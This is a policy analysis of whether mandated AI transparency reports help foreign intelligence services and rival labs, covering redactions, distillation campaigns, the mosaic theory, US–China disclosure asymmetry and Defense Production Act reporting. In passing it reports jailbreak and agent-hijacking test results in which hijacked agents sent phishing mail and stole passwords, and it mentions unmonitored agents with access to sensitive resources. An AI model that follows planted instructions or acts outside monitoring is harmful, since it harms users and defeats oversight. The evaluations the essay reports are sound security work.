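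Even a suspicious attorney general would struggle to prove that a redaction was a pretext, because embarrassing facts about frontier models are often sensitive too. A foreign intelligence service would like to know that a model scored fourteen out of twenty. A company that mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity could truthfully cite that foreign interest, and SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements is even narrower, since it covers only transparency reports and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. But the bill would probably still deter more abuse than SB 53, because an official would already have the unredacted original.

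Anthropic's record is some evidence against the most cynical view. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that the company disclosed in its August Risk Report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions from the same document, including training directly on misaligned behavior and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company determined to hide embarrassing facts would have withheld these first. But the withheld examples about monitoring were also unflattering, and readers learned of their significance only because outsiders had seen them.

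Congress could avoid the problem with a subpoena, which wouldn't require anyone to show first that a redaction was improper. Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but he wants Congress to demand the full version from Anthropic.

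## What a foreign intelligence service could learn from the disclosures

Anthropic cut evidence from METR's November assessment because it thought other AI developers could use the evidence. Whether such a cut is worth making depends on how much the evidence would have added to what those developers already knew. Similarly, the added value of a disclosure to a foreign intelligence service is how much more the service can do with the disclosure and its other sources than with those sources alone.

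Nobody can put real numbers into this formula, but it helps avoid both overstating and understating the value of a disclosure to a foreign service. An important fact can have almost no added value if the service could easily have found it itself. A fact the service would eventually have found can still be valuable if a law requires its disclosure a year earlier.

### Capabilities

The results of dangerous-capability tests look like the most sensitive information that SB 53 makes large developers publish, but companies advertise many such results anyway. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100 percent score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a general capability score for each leading model, and these scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

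A foreign service can test a released model itself, so it usually learns little from the summary that California requires. But companies often run their most worrying tests on versions that lack the usual safeguards and that customers can't buy. A foreign service can learn from the published results of those tests what a stolen copy would be able to do.

A score for an unreleased model would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than one for a released model, but California and the EU both keep such scores confidential. Even with the score, the service wouldn't learn how to build the model.

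### Training methods

A new training method is more valuable to a rival than an evaluation score because the rival can use the method directly. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes companies publish their methods. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what happens when researchers publish such work voluntarily, particularly whether publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

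According to "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other ("counterfactual possession"), and whether they could absorb and apply it. Publication therefore helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", where an attacker is good enough to use an idea but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

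Disclosure is easier to justify on these tests for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. It is often harder to justify for AI research that could be misused. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting a habit of trusting familiar voices that no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

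Chinese AI companies seem to fit the Goldilocks zone well for training methods, since they have excellent engineers but are some months behind. This is a good reason to keep methods out of mandatory disclosures, but a much weaker reason to keep safety results out. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research, code and weights, and they deliberately left aside the non-security benefits of openness, which they say include holding laboratories accountable. A two-page summary of a risk assessment also contains very little of what an attacker would need.

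Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude a company's argument that its disclosure adds nothing because a competitor is about to publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Legislators do make decisions for the whole field. When they judge what a disclosure adds, they can count theft and paid access among an adversary's other sources, but they shouldn't count the reports that their own law requires from other companies.

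### Scale and pace

SB 53 reveals only that a model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. Suppose a company went further and stated that it had used 5 × 10^26. A foreign analyst might guess that each of the company's chips delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips is then:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

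If the company says only that the model exceeds 10^26, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 29,000 chips and no maximum.

The figure of 145,000 chips is less useful than it looks because the analyst had to guess two of the three inputs. If training took 200 days, the company needed only about 72,000 chips. From the disclosure, the analyst can estimate only a total of about 14.5 million chip-days, and even that depends on the guessed chip speed.

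The analyst would also have had an estimate before the company disclosed anything. In 2025, for example, independent researchers estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, the true figure is between 2.5 × 10^26 and 10^27, which means roughly 72,000 to 290,000 chips running for 100 days. An exact disclosure would remove that uncertainty about compute, but the analyst would learn nothing new from "exceeds 10^26". The exact figure would be somewhat useful to a government planning its own chip purchases, and much more useful if the model were unreleased, because outsiders would have little basis for an estimate.

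*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made OpenAI's record of pretraining loss public in November 2026. OpenAI released the record voluntarily, and it is more revealing than a compute figure. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model.

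Outsiders quickly drew conclusions from the data, which cover 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, and that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

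The data could help a foreign laboratory decide where to put its engineers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed this. The data are limited as intelligence because they don't explain what OpenAI changed, and a rival can't score its own models on the test text, which comes from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the sudden bend in the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

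No law required OpenAI to publish any of this. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted METR assessment of Anthropic contains equivalent scores, although he has no inside information. If he is right, OpenAI published in November the kind of information that Anthropic had accepted some loss of credibility to redact that same month.

### Security weaknesses

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to work out when the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" is right and when the military maxim "loose lips sink ships" is. Disclosure can help attackers by showing them a weakness, and it can help defenders by getting more people to fix it, so the answer depends on which effect is larger. With open-source software, attackers will probably find the flaws anyway, and many programmers can help repair them. An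 army that publishes a map of its minefield helps the enemy a lot and learns very little from outsiders.

Swire's model rates factors as high or low, without numbers. According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), one factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Prior knowledge matters much more to attackers who get only one try than to those who can easily try again and again, because repeated attempts will soon reveal the defenses no matter what the defender keeps secret.

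Anyone with an account can repeatedly probe a commercial model's safeguards, so hiding a general description of them achieves little. Secrecy is more useful for protecting the computers that hold the weights, because a clumsy break-in may alert the company and outsiders can't do much to repair a network they can't see. Swire's account therefore supports SB 53's requirement that companies describe how they protect their weights, without having to disclose a network diagram.

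Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, thought Swire had badly understated how different computers are from physical things. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. Similarly, a thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the originals in place. An intruder might be able to try a company's network many times without being noticed, and secrecy about its defenses would then protect it less than the comparison with a minefield implies.

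Companies also keep secrets for reasons unrelated to attackers. Swire's later *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats competitive advantage as a separate motive, which can conflict with security. For example, a company may hide a weakness to avoid losing customers, even though publishing it would get it fixed sooner.

The weaknesses made public so far suggest that disclosure can do some good. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the research organization RAND's five-level security scale. Level one is enough to stop hobby hackers, and level five is meant to stop the world's best attackers. Google wrote in its model card for Gemini 2.5 that it was "aligned" with level two. A Chinese or Russian hacking unit is unlikely to have assumed that Google was at level five, and could find out more by attempting an attack. American voters and legislators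 can't test Google's security that way, so they learned more from its statement than the hackers did.

Arnold argues for much more secrecy around the riskiest models and bases part of his argument on a public report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The report describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, which is more alarming detail than SB 53 requires anyone to disclose. Arnold uses it to ask Congress for better defenses, and disclosure is supposed to lead to better defenses in Swire's open-source case.

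### Sites and people

The disclosure laws don't make companies publish where they train their models, but companies would have trouble hiding the sites anyway. A site with 145,000 chips draws around 200 megawatts if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Commercial satellites can photograph a building of that size, along with its substation and cooling equipment, and the developer usually needs permits from local officials who keep public records. Satellite images don't show which model is being trained inside, so a law that made companies disclose which model was trained in which building would reveal information that the images don't.

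Researchers sign their papers, describe their jobs on professional networks and answer recruitment advertisements that specify the skills a company lacks. A foreign service looking for someone to bribe or blackmail can start with these sources. It would learn hardly any names from a transparency report, which California requires to include the company's website and a way to contact the company.

### Buying, copying and stealing

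The methods that foreign companies have used give them much more than documents do. The best-documented method is distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

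Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. The Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) relays the figures. They had grown again by September, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
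|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together, but they suggest a steep increase. The June figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, and by the summer the daily peak was almost 3 million.

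MiniMax's behavior shows that companies copying AI models have little need to wait for a disclosure document. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Most of the copying, though, has targeted models below the top tier. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

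The US government broadly agrees with Anthropic. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models. Their joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data.

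These claims deserve some caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the published figures measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Even if the agencies exaggerate distillation's importance, copying on this scale must be valuable to the companies that pay for it.

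Some Chinese companies can buy advanced AI services legally. 台灣產經新聞網, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed selling such services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although a few of the strongest models were off limits. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it links to China's military.

A foreign intelligence service can steal what customers never see, such as chip designs, training methods and unreleased models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins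 thousands of them into a supercomputer, details that nobody could have reconstructed from a safety framework.

Ding was an insider, but outsiders have gained access too. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The AI Frontiers article concludes that companies should tell the government more about their unreleased models and security plans, because officials can't help protect what they don't know about.

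### Has a mandated disclosure helped an adversary?

There appears to be no public evidence that a foreign government or company has gained from a legally required AI disclosure. The public cases involve fake accounts, resellers, legal purchases, hackers and a disloyal employee. In September, the three agencies recommended that companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share more intelligence with each other. They didn't blame transparency rules, although they had an obvious opportunity to do so if they thought the rules were part of the problem.

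The lack of publicly known cases doesn't prove that the disclosures are harmless. The laws are very new, whereas RAND's 2004 study of public maps and data could examine a long-established body of public information. A foreign analyst who reads a transparency report leaves no trace, and American intelligence agencies may know of cases that they keep classified. Still, people who want to weaken the disclosure laws because of espionage are asking the public to give up something definite to protect against a harm that nobody has yet shown.

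### The mosaic argument

Defenders of secrecy have an answer, which is that the harm comes from combinations and so won't be visible in any single document. In its full form, the mosaic argument needs five premises:

1. An adversary will see the disclosed fact.
2. The adversary has other facts that fit with it, or can get them.
3. Together, these facts reveal something that none of them reveals alone.
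4. The adversary can use what they reveal to do real harm.
5. The adversary couldn't have filled the gap from another source.

The first three premises are often true. Anthropic, for example, assembled a mosaic when it worked out who was copying Claude. It matched data from the suspicious accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, who presumably saw no harm in listing their jobs online. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's public product plans.

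Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that the theory is uncontroversial as a factual claim. It becomes controversial when a government uses it to justify withholding a particular document. American courts have been receptive to that argument, and often quote a line from the Supreme Court's decision in *CIA v. Sims*, reproduced in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, that a fact may look trivial to the uninformed but very important to someone who can see the whole scene. A judge who takes that seriously will hesitate to overrule an intelligence agency about anything.

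David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the first detailed study of how agencies use the theory in FOIA cases, a 2005 note (listed on the Yale Law Journal's *David E. Pozen* page). He found that agencies began to assert it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen thought the theory essentially valid, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could falsify, since a requester doesn't know what other facts the adversary has and the agency can decline to say. He also thought this use was in tension with FOIA's text and purpose, because the Act requires agencies to justify withholding a record, and a theory that covers any record makes the justification automatic. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

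For AI, this would mean making the agency or company specify the other pieces, in a closed hearing if necessary, and then checking the fourth and fifth premises. Training compute is a good test case. If a law made OpenAI publish the exact compute for each of the 13 models whose loss it has already disclosed, an adversary could combine the two series and see whether the rapid improvement since early 2026 came from more chips or from better methods. A Chinese laboratory short of chips would very much like to know, because it could hope to copy better methods. So the first four premises hold reasonably well.

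Exact compute figures for released models would add only a little to what a competent foreign analyst could already work out. If OpenAI's methods had become ten times as efficient, an outside estimate of compute that was off by a factor of two would still reveal most of the gain. Smaller companies also advertise that such gains are possible. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI startup Magic, reports matching a leading DeepSeek base model with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for around $500,000. The mosaic argument, that individually harmless disclosures can be combined to reveal a secret, would be much stronger for a model that OpenAI hasn't released or described, because the analyst would have no good estimate to start from.

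## Unequal openness between democratic and authoritarian states

The mosaic argument concerns facts that an adversary can combine. A broader worry is that democracies make their AI companies publish information, which authoritarian rivals read without publishing their own in return. Each new disclosure law therefore moves knowledge in one direction, and over time a democracy may end up educating its competitor. The rival in this argument is nearly always China, because no other authoritarian country has developers close to the frontier.

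Chinese companies and intelligence services surely read what American companies publish. But the argument also depends on three less certain claims: that Chinese developers publish much less than American ones, that disclosure laws cause the difference, and that the knowledge is worth having. For released models, the disclosures these laws require seem to add little intelligence value.

### What China requires and what it publishes

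China regulates AI companies heavily, but mostly in private. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must assess the security of any generative AI service they offer to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system. Companies that build on another company's filed model complete a simpler registration with a local office. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) reports 796 filed services and 481 registered applications by the end of February 2026. Each live product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number.

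China's public gets a list of services and companies, and a short description of each registered algorithm. The state receives far more. In 2024 guidance, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse, and to show that it refuses at least 95 percent of the latter. Companies also upload a security self-assessment to the algorithm registry. The public can't read these assessments, so Carnegie Endowment (2022) could only guess at what "security" means in them. It might mean control of public expression, the main concern of the registry's rules, or it might also include misuse and attacks on the model.

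Companies have good reason to comply. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, and that app stores must check compliance before they list a service. AI companions that reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, now need a security assessment by the CAC.

However, these rules are not mainly about catastrophic risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports the view of Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan that China's frontier rules don't require regular adversarial testing and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. The same newsletter describes how CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated two high risk and nine medium risk but anonymized most of the results, so Chinese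 readers could learn that some domestic models were high risk but not which ones.

China's state secrets law, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. The revision added a looser category called "work secrets", for official information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if leaked. China also has rules on open government information, but they exempt state secrets, and courts rarely question a classification. Chinese officials can therefore hide an alarming test result more easily than American officials can.

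In China, people who handle state secrets need permission to go abroad, and the authorities have reportedly extended some of this caution to private AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. If these reports are right, the Chinese government worries about what its researchers know, even though it lets their employers publish a great deal.

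On paper, China's system and the EU AI Act both give the regulator the details and the public a summary, and neither covers models that a company hasn't yet offered to anyone. The main difference is that European journalists, courts and opposition politicians can challenge the AI Office when it fails, while the CAC faces little such pressure.

### What Chinese developers publish by choice

China's record supports the asymmetry argument as it applies to governments, but Chinese companies publish a lot of what American companies most want to protect, including model weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, describes a model that Z.ai released in June under a license that lets almost anyone use, change and resell it. The model is a 1.51-terabyte download and has 753 billion parameters, of which it uses about 40 billion at a time.

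Chinese developers also write detailed technical reports. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai trained an earlier model in the series on 28.5 trillion tokens, used its own open-source software for the later stages, and borrowed a method from DeepSeek for handling long texts more cheaply. From this an outsider can estimate something that no American law makes a company publish. Engineers usually count six operations per active parameter per token, and GLM-5 is about the same size as GLM-5.2, so pretraining took roughly:

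6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fifteenth of California's threshold, though the true total is higher because this figure leaves out the later stages of training. Still, an American analyst can make this estimate for a leading Chinese model in a minute, while a Chinese analyst can't make it for Claude or GPT-6.

There are limits to this openness. NVIDIA, which hosts GLM-5.2, lists the size of the model's training data and Z.ai's method of collecting it as undisclosed. Companies can also decide to stop releasing weights, and Alibaba has already withheld those of Qwen3-Max. A company that is behind also gives away less when it publishes. A method from the leading American laboratory would probably be worth more to DeepSeek than DeepSeek's methods are to that laboratory, so comparing how many pages each side publishes makes the exchange look more equal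 than it is.

### Methods and risks compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The table gives the share of questions that each of five companies satisfied in each of five areas.

| Area | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information, such as size and architecture | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
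| Training compute and hardware | 44% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Risks and their evaluation | 20% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

The Chinese companies score higher on disclosing how they built their models, but mostly much lower on disclosing the models' risks. Each area contains only four to nine questions, so a single answer can change a company's score in that area by as much as 25 points. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025. Google and OpenAI submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to collect the information on the other three companies. Wan and colleagues add that they may have missed some Chinese disclosures, even with a Chinese speaker on the team, and that Chinese companies may answer to their government in ways the index doesn't measure.

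American companies are also less open than proponents of the asymmetry argument assume. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the 2025 edition kept only nine of the previous year's questions unchanged, so the size of the fall doesn't mean much. OpenAI and Anthropic each satisfied at most three of the 34 questions about data, compute and other inputs.

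The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer assessment published in July, finds a similar gap on risks. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and a panel of experts graded nine companies for the index. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek each received an F for risk assessment, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. But neither had Mistral, a French company subject to the world's most demanding AI law, and it received the lowest overall score. Elon Musk's xAI also failed overall. The index relies mostly on public information, so an F can mean that a company does poor safety work or that it doesn't publish the work it does.

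American companies disclose more about the dangers of AI, while Chinese companies disclose more about its engineering. An authoritarian rival trying to catch up would much prefer the engineering information. Legislation had little to do with either kind of disclosure, since nearly everything in the 2025 index predates SB 53.

### Testing a rival's models

A government that can download a Chinese model can assess its risks itself, without waiting for the developer to publish an assessment. The United States gave this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

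NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first of these in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On software engineering and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

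DeepSeek had little reason to publish these findings itself, but they were useful to any business thinking of building on its models. Many businesses were considering it, given that downloads of the models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

The second DeepSeek evaluation, published by CAISI (2026) in May, shows why outside testing matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private programming test that no developer could have trained on, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, which makes it harder to accuse it of choosing tests that favored American companies.

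CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive than a similar American model. CAISI's decision to report the change suggests that it wasn't only seeking good publicity for American AI.

Both evaluations predate the reported halt to CAISI's publications in June 2026. After that report, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he said the DeepSeek findings help businesses that want to avoid unsafe Chinese models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) filled an even clearer gap in a developer's reporting by covering hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had reported no results. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building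 working software exploits. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same conclusion from its own narrow cyber tests.

Z.ai was more forthcoming about its next model in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published scores on two hacking benchmarks and withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. This suggests that Chinese developers' silence about risk isn't permanent, though it would be a stretch to credit CAISI with the change.

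Testing can't replace everything a developer might disclose. CAISI can measure what GLM-5.2 does, but it can't find out whether Z.ai's managers ignored a warning, how many incidents the company has had, or what it is running in-house. Testing also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release weights. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. If those companies closed their models, CAISI would have to send its private test questions to their servers, where the questions might not stay private.

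### Does openness weaken democracies?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether open countries are at a disadvantage against closed ones. They have mostly studied military crises and arms control, but their reasoning applies fairly well to AI transparency laws.

Kenneth Schultz made the best-known argument for openness in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). A government in a crisis has an incentive to exaggerate how willing it is to fight, so foreign governments discount what it says. A democracy also has an opposition party, which knows something about the likely costs of war and wants to win the next election. The opposition will normally attack a threat that it expects to end badly. If it supports the government instead, the threat is more believable, because the opposition has no particular reason to help the government bluff. Democracies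 therefore find it harder to bluff, and their sincere threats are more credible.

Outside evaluators can similarly help others judge an AI company's assurances. When METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, its agreement was more credible because it also criticized the company's evidence and monitoring. Foreign governments have no such independent evaluation of a Chinese company's assurances.

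The evidence for Schultz's theory is disputed. He found that countries resisted less often when a democracy threatened them. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, objected that many of the disputes in the data behind such studies involved no threats. In cases that did, they found that democracies' threats worked no better than other states'.

Finel and Lord doubted that more information makes a country easier to understand. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), they found that transparency often made crises worse. Open societies produce so much information that foreigners can find support for whatever they already believe, and the press pays more attention to belligerent statements than to conciliatory ones. CAISI's first DeepSeek announcement shows how this could happen with AI. It included careful test results, but it also quoted Commerce Secretary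 Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which a reader in Beijing could easily have taken as the main point.

A short statement in a standard format, with an outside reviewer's opinion attached, is harder to misread than a thousand pages of system cards and interviews. The risk of misreading is therefore a reason to make disclosures clearer, and only a weak reason to disclose less.

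Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) provides the best theoretical support for the asymmetry argument. Two countries can both gain by limiting their weapons, but each has to check that the other is complying. Inspections that reveal enough to reassure the other side may also reveal enough to help it attack, and in those cases the countries reach no agreement. The paper's main case is Iraq's weapons programs.

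Whether disclosing information about AI reassures a rival or helps it compete depends on what is disclosed. A rival that learned a company's training methods could copy them and would hardly be reassured. If it learned that an independent auditor had found the company was keeping its promise to hold back dangerous models, it would be somewhat reassured and would gain almost nothing it could use. Exact compute figures for an unreleased model are a hard case because they would help verify a limit on training but also show a competitor what to aim for.

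### Less disclosure, or disclosure of different things

The unequal openness of democratic and authoritarian states is a good reason to keep training methods private, but a much weaker reason to cut risk assessments. China wouldn't publish more if California published less, and Americans would lose access to risk assessments, an area where their companies are ahead and the kind of information that helps a competitor least.

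Companies can disclose their security practices, at least in outline, as they can their risk assessments. By 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed how they protect their model weights. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

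The argument is strongest for unreleased models. Nobody outside China can download a model that DeepSeek is still using in-house, so there is no Chinese equivalent to American evidence about in-house models. It seems reasonable to publish conclusions about these models and leave the detailed evidence with a regulator or an outside reviewer until the models are released. A treaty with China on frontier AI would require some exchange of this evidence, and the United States could fairly insist that China share its own.

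Democracies can also impose some reciprocity by law. Under the EU AI Act, Chinese companies that put models on the European market must publish the same summary of their training data as other companies. But open-source models are exempt from most of the technical documentation unless they pose systemic risk, and GLM-5's pretraining used slightly less than the threshold for systemic risk of 10^25 floating-point operations. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the voluntary Code of Practice when the transparency index came out, so the Commission would have to pursue them under the Act itself.

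Secrecy also makes American AI less competitive abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that the United States may push other countries toward open models by restricting access to frontier models on criteria that outsiders can't see. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Those customers can inspect the Chinese models' weights themselves. American companies that keep their weights closed have to give customers another reason to trust them, and published safety evidence is one of the few they can offer.

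## Reporting of large training runs under the Defense Production Act

The United States has already tried having a regulator hold the evidence about unreleased models. An executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make AI companies report their largest training runs, including planned ones, and the department promised to keep the reports confidential. The order lasted less than fifteen months. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that American industry could supply the military.

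### How an industrial law came to cover AI

The original Act gave the president seven sets of powers. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The surviving parts let the president pay companies to expand production and require them to fill government orders first. Section 705, which also survives, lets the president collect information.

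Section 705 (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. In 2003 Congress made clear that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, and its predecessors have surveyed companies for such studies since the mid-1980s. Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

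Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure. By 2023, a president could use the Act to seek information from AI companies without waiting for Congress.

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 used it. The order covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be. The examples include helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A company couldn't escape the definition by adding safeguards to the version it sold. It had to tell the department about:

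- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and what the company did in response
- other matters affecting the models' safety, reliability or risk to national security

Anyone who acquired a sufficiently large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, which the disclosure laws don't require.

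### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS first sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

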